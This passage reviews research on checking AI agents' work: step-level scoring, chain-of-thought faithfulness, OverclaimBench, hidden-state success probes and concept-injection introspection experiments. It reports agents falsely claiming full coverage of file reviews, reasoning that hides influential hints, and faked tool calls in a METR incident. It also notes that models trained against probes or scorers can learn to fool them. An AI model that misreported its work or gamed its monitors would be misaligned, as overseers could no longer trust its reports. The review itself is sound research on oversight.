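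Step labels help mainly by showing where the error is, which eases the credit assignment problem. Even labels estimated by sampling give some of this information. When used to choose among 256 solutions, Math-Shepherd's scorer beat an outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points on 500 of the harder problems and by less on school arithmetic.

### Scoring the steps of agents

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that trained step scorers mostly failed to generalize to harder mathematics and did worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step. Agents' steps are also hard to score because a step may be neither right nor wrong. For example, it can be sensible to open a file that turns out to be irrelevant.

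*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labelled a step +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. Five models attempted 200 tasks, producing 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps in total. Two human experts labelled every step of each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

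The tasks came from four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calling software tools over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a company's rules).

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps in successful runs | 14.0% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Wrong steps in failed runs | 64.6% | 62.6% | 31.9% | 48.0% |
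| Correct steps in failed runs | 25.5% | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% |

These figures show the size of the credit assignment problem for agents. On BFCL, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed runs were correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that training on whole-run verdicts also reinforces the wrong steps in successful runs.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps, averaged over the four benchmarks. This is close to the most one could hope for, since a fresh group of annotators agreed with the original labels on roughly 84% of steps. But the model identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs, and an agent needs to find that step to go back and repair its work. Models labelled too many steps as correct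 and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

An agent in the middle of a run would have a harder job than these judges, which could read each run to its end. The share of correct steps can also be misleading. The weakest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because on hard tasks it gave up early, before its errors could multiply. An agent that measured its progress by this share would be rewarded for giving up early.

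When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, its agreement with the experts on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Using such a scorer to train the agent is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step scorers inherit the flaws of their labels, and that a model trained to maximize their scores can exploit those flaws without reasoning any better.

### Whether the reasoning shows what drove the answer

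Checking the written steps assumes that they have something to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers test that assumption by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researchers ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the hint presumably influenced it, and its reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint. Researchers usually find that models don't always mention the hints that influenced them, as Anthropic researchers report in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

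*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on 12 reasoning models. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend heavily on the method of judging. They come from a Claude Sonnet model that read the reasoning, while a two-stage method gave an average of 82.6%. Sonnet also rated the larger of two related OLMo models as more faithful than the smaller (81.0% against 56.9%), but the two-stage method rated the smaller one higher (80.2% against 71.9%). The wide spread between models is probably real, but the percentage for any particular model is unreliable.

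*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some force, because a hint might prompt a model to look for arguments for C, and one of those arguments might then decide the answer. The written reasoning would omit the hint's role but still give the argument that decided the answer. The paper's experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in the reasoning models that run today's agents.

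How much an omission matters depends on the purpose of the check. A valid proof stays valid even if the model guessed the theorem from a hint and worked backwards, so a step checker can assess the proof without knowing where it came from. But the omission matters to anyone who wants to predict the agent's next mistake. An agent that defers to professors will go wrong when the professor is wrong, and readers will have no warning if its written reasoning leaves out that deference.

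### Comparing the report with the record

An agent's final report can also describe work that the agent did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Each task requires a one-page brief on a collection of files in which the researchers had planted defects.

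| Task | Files scored | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The planted defects include stored payment-card numbers, a fraud alarm that triggers nothing and a backup job that reports success while failing. Every collection fits into every model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts applied no pressure and included a request for the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

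The study tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and four open-weight models. The proprietary models ran in their makers' coding tools. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A file counted as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. This standard is lenient because an agent could read one line of a long file and the file would still count. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each report with the list of untouched files and sorted the incomplete reviews by how the reports described them.

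| Type of run | Runs | Share of runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the report claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) had misleading reports, which either contained a false claim of full coverage or did not mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's misleading reports all contained a false claim of full coverage, while Grok 4.6's reports rarely did and usually just omitted the gap.

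OverclaimBench checks only whether the report matches the action log, so it requires no guess about intent. Calling a false report a lie would require knowing what the model believed or was trying to achieve. If an agent writes that it read all 240 proofs but its tool results contain text from only 90, the statement is false, whether the cause was deception, carelessness or losing count. The agent also had access to this evidence, since the tool results were in its own context. The hint test has no such simple record, because it has to establish what caused an answer.

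Agents that falsely claimed full coverage in their reviews missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. They missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they made the claim, but the claim hid this from the user. When all the lines needed to spot a defect had appeared in an agent's tool results, its report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, partly because many of their reviews came from the proof task, where defects were hard to find, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

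Even when a model had read the file, its report could be wrong. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without noting the change, and approved the proof. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers' interpretation is that the model seems to have recognized a familiar argument and described that instead of the text it was given.

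In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, they either required or forbade subagents, which are extra agents that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, even though their share of the incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The agents did more of the work but were no better at admitting what they had left undone.

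Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit Højmark and colleagues' experiments on grader preferences. Smyth and colleagues also note that OpenAI had tried to correct false claims in an earlier model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

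None of these rates applies to everyday use. The researchers built large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That figure is not directly comparable, because it counts only severe cases among all sessions, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap among incomplete reviews. But a request to review hundreds of files is closer to the OverclaimBench tasks than to an average session.

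The comparison also depends on a trustworthy log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faked calls would be easier to detect if the harness recorded actions somewhere the agent can't edit.

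### What each kind of check misses

Process checks catch damage that a check of the result would miss. An agent may email the wrong person and then book the right flight, and a test of the reservation database would still pass. Fan and colleagues stress that agents' mistakes, unlike algebra errors, are often impossible to undo. Process checks also work where no test exists. A security review has no test suite, but anyone with the log can see which files the agent opened. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses process checks in training, rewarding intermediate work that meets stated conditions and is supported by the recorded evidence separately from the final answer.

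However, a scorer that rates one step at a time would have trouble detecting an incomplete review. Each time the agent opened one of the 90 proofs, it took a reasonable step, but it never opened the other 150. Finding that omission requires a list of what the agent should have done.

Outcome checks catch errors that look like good reasoning. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution gave 1/6, on the grounds that five of the 30 possible exchanges work, one for each color. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the color she moved, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3. The process reward model did not catch the mistake. An answer key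 or a short simulation would have exposed it. Similarly, reading the code of the products in the AgentSWE experiment revealed little compared with running it.

The two kinds of check miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. Fan and colleagues had models choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task in a set. When DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, chose the first attempt it judged successful, it was correct on 56.6% of tasks. When it used step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful, it was correct on 64.2%. All five models tested improved with the combined method, but the percentages imply that there were only 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain amounts to four tasks and Gemini's to one. At least one attempt was correct on 77.4% of tasks, so even the combined method missed an available right answer on 13.2% of all tasks.

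Checking the final result before rewarding the reasoning can also prevent a scorer's flaws from doing harm. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a training method for code that rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct, so a model can't earn that reward with plausible steps that lead to a broken program. The method works only where there is a test of the program, but Uesato and colleagues recommend process-based feedback chiefly for tasks without a reliable and complete measure of success. Such feedback requires someone who understands the work well enough to judge a step. A person can measure the area and power consumption of a finished chip layout without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

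## Reading signs of success from a model's internal activations

A model's written steps can look sound when the solution is wrong. A success probe ignores the text and works from the activations behind it. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer builds on. In a model the size of Qwen-14B the list has 5,120 numbers. Building a probe takes four steps:

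1. Run the agent on many tasks and save the hidden states at chosen points, such as the end of each command.
2. Label each run as a success or a failure, usually with the benchmark's tests.
3. Fit a classifier to the saved states and labels.
4. Score runs on tasks that played no part in the fitting.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight:

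probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, w · h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred runs, the formula can fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers compress the states first or penalize large weights. The fourth step needs care when the data include several attempts at each task. If attempts at the same task are in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing which tasks fail.

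A probe requires access to the model's activations, but running one takes little computation. Mammen and colleagues estimate that it takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per action.

### Two probes for agents

They ran three open-weight coding models on 200 shell tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems, with at most ten turns per task. They built two kinds of probe.

The first, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, tracks how the hidden state moves between points in the run, such as the end of a thought, the end of an action and the arrival of feedback. One of its 28 measurements is path efficiency:

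path efficiency = distance from first state to last / total distance travelled

If the state travels 10 units in all and ends 8 units from where it began, the efficiency is 0.8, and if it ends 1 unit away, the efficiency is 0.1. The classifier's only inputs are measurements like these, not the states themselves.

The second method, the Action Representation Probe, does use the contents of the states. It takes the final layer's state at the end of each action, averages these states over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. It leaves out the final "submit" action so that the classifier can't use the form of that command as a shortcut.

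For comparison, the researchers used two predictors based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. One averages these probabilities, and the other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses 48 measurements of how they change during the run. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen-14B.

| Task | Average token probability | HTC | Movement of states | States at actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
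| Shell | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |

The action probe scored highest in eight of the nine pairings of a model with a type of task, and the movement probe scored highest in the other. The movement probe beat HTC in only five, so the contents of the states seem to matter more than how far they move. Better discrimination didn't always bring better calibration. On SQL with Qwen-14B, the action probe had a calibration error of 0.055, compared with 0.018 for average token probability.

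Mammen and colleagues suggest using the action probe to call in a person before the agent does something wrong. But the scores in the table come from averages over whole runs, so they don't show how accurate the probe would be halfway through.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A larger problem is that a probe could reach 0.842 either by detecting that a run is going wrong or by recognizing that the task is hard. This design cannot separate the two because each model attempted each task only once, with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), so no model both succeeded and failed at the same task.

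Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated them by using data in which the same model attempts the same task many times. They split the usual AUROC, which pools runs from all tasks, into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

The weight w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. For the two Django repairs, solved nine times and once in ten attempts, the 18 tied pairs are the ones from the same repair. The predictor that knew only the task ranked 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, which is 0.988:

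0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90

As the number of tasks grows, the first term shrinks almost to zero. For 500 tasks, half of each kind, with ten attempts at each, w would be about 0.07%. This is close to the figure for one of the researchers' real collections, which has the same number of tasks and attempts. In all their collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different model–task combinations. A monitor could go from chance to perfect at telling good runs from bad runs of the same task, and its pooled AUROC would change by less than 0.001.

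The table shows the difference on about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The first four predictors used observable behavior, such as message lengths and error messages.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails at this task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

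The predictor with the best pooled score uses no information from the run. But the signal within tasks grows as the run goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the signal grows not only because short runs drop out of the later rows.

Hidden states might hold information that behavior doesn't show, so the researchers also probed two open models for signs of success after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The same states identified the code repository almost perfectly and also encoded the length of the run. The probe also found a planted signal that gave away the outcome, which showed that the method worked. For the first model, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.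 The probes were linear, and for that model the researchers had to leave out runs longer than 16,000 tokens.

A month earlier, Bulut (2026) reported a similar result in mathematics in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts, after only four tokens of reasoning, whether a solution will be correct. On public data with 256 attempts at each problem, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance. After four tokens the model has written almost nothing, so nearly all the information in the hidden state comes from the problem.

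Bulut did find a little information about individual attempts in the model's activations. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems where the model rarely failed. On two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered almost without reasoning.

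*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes can predict a model's success in mathematics and programming before it writes anything, and that the difficulty they detect is specific to the model and differs from human ratings. An agent could use such a forecast to choose between tasks or to pass a hard one to a different model. Difficulty also seems to be the part of the signal that transfers best. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained predictors on one programming benchmark and tested them on another. The predictors could still judge, to some extent, whether a program was correct, largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less able to rank programs written for the same problem.

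### When to abort a run

A harness that reads a probe during a run can stop the run early and save the remaining tokens. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested three small models on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes. A separate probe scored the run after each of the first six rounds, and the harness stopped the run if the predicted chance of failure was too high. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe used after the first round had an AUROC of 0.86.

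The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues measure this by recall, the share of such runs that pass every check. Recall depends on how much the checks overlap. If two checks each pass 98% of good runs, recall is 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones. The researchers therefore chose the thresholds for all six checks together. With recall set at 90%, they saved 24.7% to 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment.

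They also calculated how much data a guarantee requires. If the true recall is r, the chance that n good runs all survive the checks is r^n. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, 0.99^n must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 299 successful test runs, all of which the harness let finish. An agent that succeeds a tenth of the time would need about 3,000 runs to produce that many successes.

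However, these savings may come largely from giving up on hard tasks. The researchers had data from four or eight attempts at each task but report only pooled scores. They also measured how many tokens were saved, but not what the agent could have achieved with them.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues counted how many tasks an agent would solve within a fixed token budget by replaying recorded runs on 250 tasks. After five turns, one policy stopped runs that a behavior-based monitor predicted would fail. Another policy, called allocation, never stopped a run but prioritized tasks with a good estimated chance of success for the tokens they would need. Its initial estimates came from another model's record on the same tasks. The stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to allocation changed the number of tasks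 solved by between −4.2 and −0.6, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The researchers simulated monitors of different quality to find out how accurate one must be for stopping runs to help. Stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. On a second set of tasks, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

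Some simple arithmetic shows why the requirement is so high. Suppose an agent keeps attempting tasks of equal difficulty, and all full runs use the same number of tokens. A harness checks each run after a fraction c of those tokens. If s is the success rate without any stopping, the check raises the number of successes per token only if

d / f > (1 − (1 − c)s) / ((1 − c)(1 − s))

where d is the share of failing runs that it stops and f is the share of good runs that it stops. With a success rate of 50% and a check 40% of the way through, the right-hand side is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. A monitor that stops half of the failing runs and a fifth of the good ones only just meets this condition. With a success rate of 90%, failing runs must be 7.7 times as likely to be stopped as good ones. Good allocation sends the agent to tasks that it usually solves, which leaves fewer failures to catch and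 probably explains part of the high thresholds.

These thresholds come from replays of recorded runs and would differ for other tasks and budgets. How well predictors work also depends on the agent. In one collection of 17 models, behavior-based predictors had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so their probes may have detected more about individual runs than the same method would in a stronger agent.

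### Right and wrong answers to the same question

The best evidence that hidden states contain information about more than difficulty comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, but Ouro-RLTT passes it through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can read each layer four times.

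The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second, harder set, Kirin gave the comparison predictor six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The comparison predictor then had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe had 0.683, so differences in question difficulty could account for much of the probe's earlier advantage.

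Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), while the comparison predictor did so 52% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain the probe's result, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

The probe may mostly detect that the model is rushing to a conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs where the wrong answer did not finish first. The same information was also in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in those 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. On school arithmetic, and with a closely related model, the probe's results were too close to chance to show whether the signal was there.

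Looping did make it easier to read from an early layer which of several finished answers was best. A probe there picked the best one in 40% of cases after the first pass through the layers, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. But a similar probe also worked on an ordinary model, so looping isn't necessary for this.

Kirin tested seven ways of pushing the model's hidden states in a direction linked to success, and none consistently improved its answers. The probe was more useful for deciding which finished answers to trust. When the system accepted only the 70% of answers that the probe scored highest, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by features such as length and token probability. The probe in this test read nearly the whole solution, by which point the model had often stated its conclusion.

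Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar result in ordinary models. On mathematics problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Its activations therefore contained far more information about success than its stated confidence did.

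Much of the 0.95 probably came from recognizing hard problems, and it is less clear how much of that information concerned the particular attempt. On 18 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, wrong attempts did get higher error scores on average. But choosing between attempts at the same problem removes difficulty as a clue. When the probe chose among 12 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

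The researchers call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", because attempts to change it did not correct the reasoning. Pushing the hidden states away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four points. Mixing in states from a correct attempt lowered accuracy, in one version to zero for the 3B model. That drop shows that the edit disrupted the model's processing, but it gives little evidence about whether the signal plays a part in the model's reasoning without intervention.

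### Failures that a probe misses

A forecast of failure is more useful if it also indicates what to do next. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to two sizes of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sorted the wrong solutions into three types by restarting the model from many points along each one. The table shows how often a probe trained on final answers missed each type in the larger model. A miss means the probe gave a wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being correct.

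| Type of failure | Restarts that succeed | Reasonable response | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | Almost none, even from the beginning | Stop or get help | Within two points of 81% |
| Lost partway | Some before a certain step, almost none after it | Go back to before that step | 81% |
| Near miss | Some from every point tested | Try again | 47% |

Most solutions in the data were correct, so a calibrated probe starts from a high estimate and many wrong solutions stay above 50%. A stricter cutoff would catch more of them, but it would also reject more correct ones and would not change the order of the scores. Subhnil and colleagues found that the probe usually scored solutions lost partway, which the model could no longer rescue, higher than near misses. After the researchers accounted for length, difficulty and similar factors, the gap in miss rates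 between the two groups was 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller.

A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates of the restarts instead of on final answers. It tended to score near misses above solutions that were lost partway, the opposite of the first probe. A randomly chosen solution that was lost partway outscored a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76 under the first probe and 0.40 under the second. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

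Finding the step where a solution was lost was harder still. That step usually comes about 70% to 75% of the way through. In all ten runs with the smaller model, a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the solution's length did at least as well as a probe trained to find the step. Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may hold some information about where the step is. The test could have missed more of this information because the labels relied on only a few restarts from each point, and for about half the solutions the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one.

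### Whether a probe counts as self-assessment

If the agent is defined as the model plus its harness, a probe can be part of the agent's self-assessment. The harness reads the probe's score and stops the run or starts another attempt, which gives the system both monitoring and control. In nearly all the experiments above, though, the researchers computed the scores from saved runs, so no agent used them while working.

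Claiming that the model is assessing itself goes much further than claiming that a probe can predict failure from its activations. The probe learns from test results which patterns of activations go with failure, and the method doesn't require the model to make the same link. The probe may combine facts that the model never uses to judge its work, such as which repository it is in. The opposite rankings in Subhnil and colleagues' experiment are further evidence that the hidden states don't simply contain a ready-made verdict. Kirin calls this kind of information "proto-introspection" because the results don't show that the model itself has access to it. Testing whether a model's own reports draw on its internal states requires different experiments.

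A probe comes closer to the model's own assessment if it reads something that affects the model's judgement. Campos and colleagues gave a model a programming problem and a program, asked whether the program was correct, and searched for a small part of the hidden state that controlled the answer. They tested for this control by copying the part from a case where the model said "yes" into a case where it said "no" and checking whether the answer changed to "yes". In Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only this part was a better predictor of whether the answer was right than the model's confidence in it. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher on familiar data and 0.09 higher when the programming language changed.

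Even this evidence is limited. The advantage did not appear consistently in a second model, gpt-oss, or when the benchmark changed. Copying activations can also create effects that don't occur in normal operation, so a component that can change the verdict may not be what normally determines it.

Developers could also build the connection through training, by rewarding a model when a probe predicts success. Kadavath and colleagues did something related when they trained a model to predict, through an extra output, whether it knew an answer. But as Kirin points out, a model trained to satisfy a probe can learn to fool it. Its activations would then look more like those of successful runs whether or not its work had improved, and the probe would no longer be reliable for deciding when to stop.

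## Whether models can report their own internal states

An agent that writes "I'm not sure this step is right" may be reporting something about its own processing, repeating a phrase that is common in its training data, or reacting to hedged wording in its earlier text. The sentence looks the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart just by talking to the model. Researchers therefore change the model's activations directly, so that they know what the internal state is and can check whether the model's answer changes with it.

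### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Suppose an agent reports that it has lost track of one condition in a long proof. The report is accurate if the agent's activations no longer carry that condition, and grounded if the loss caused the report. A model that writes the same thing in every long proof will sometimes be right, but its reports aren't grounded. Internality requires the cause to act inside the model and not through text the model has already written. An agent that notices the omission by rereading its proof has done a useful check, but its report doesn't meet this criterion because it relies on text that anyone else could read.

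The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to define. It requires the model to have some internal record of its state as a state, such as "a thought about love", before or during the report. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to answer the question, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had no internal record of its own state before it produced the word.

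Nobody can yet read such a record directly, so Lindsey tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. To answer correctly after a push toward "love", the model must also make a judgement about its own state, because the push does not by itself produce the word "yes".

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, first published in October 2025, works like this:

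1. Record the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a list of numbers, called a concept vector, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector v to the hidden state h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α, from just before the question to the end of the answer: new h = h + α × v.
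4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Repeat the question with no injection, to measure false alarms.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The required order excludes cases where a model starts writing about bread, for example, and infers the detection from its own text. With 50 concepts and the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

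Even at the best settings, the model usually failed to report the injected concept. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or become incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", one answer denied that there was any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the model's choice of words, even though the model did not report it.

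To compare these results with the confidence scores and probes, we can convert a yes-or-no report into an AUROC:

AUROC = 1/2 + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

A model that reports a fifth of the injections and never gives a false alarm has an AUROC of 0.60. If half of the trials contain an injection, a trial in which this model reports none still has a 44% chance of containing one, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that there was no injection.

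The prompt also told the models what to look for, which an agent at work wouldn't know. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Whether an output was the model's own

Another of Lindsey's experiments was closer to an agent's situation, because the model judged something it had apparently just done. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but used a prefill, writing the model's reply for it, to make the answer an unrelated word such as "bread". On the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically called it an accident.

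Lindsey then injected the bread vector while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in one example it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the matching concept after the reply had no such effect. Lindsey also injected unrelated concepts to check that the match mattered. The model's judgment about whether it had meant the word therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and not only on how odd the word looked in the text.

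This effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Models detected injected thoughts best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, but injecting there did not produce this effect. Lindsey concludes that models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of introspection, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

An agent could use this ability to recognize text that someone else inserted into its record. It would help much less with the agent's own mistakes, because the check compares an output with the intention behind it. If an agent misreads a requirement and writes code based on that misreading, the code agrees with its earlier activations and should pass the check. Models left many of the errors that Tsui planted in their replies uncorrected, even though they had not written those errors themselves.

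### How a disturbance becomes a report

Lindsey could not say how the models did this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, traces the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers broke the computation down into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text or meaning. The model answers "No" by default because "gate" features push it toward that answer. Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" respond to disturbances in different directions and together suppress the gates. When they suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection. When the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

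Macar and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B gained this ability during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. They tested saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and it could not tell injected trials from clean ones after pretraining or after fine-tuning on good example responses. In the researchers' own training runs, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was +14 points with preference pairs and −14 points with only the better response from each pair. The ability remained when any one topic was removed from the training pairs.

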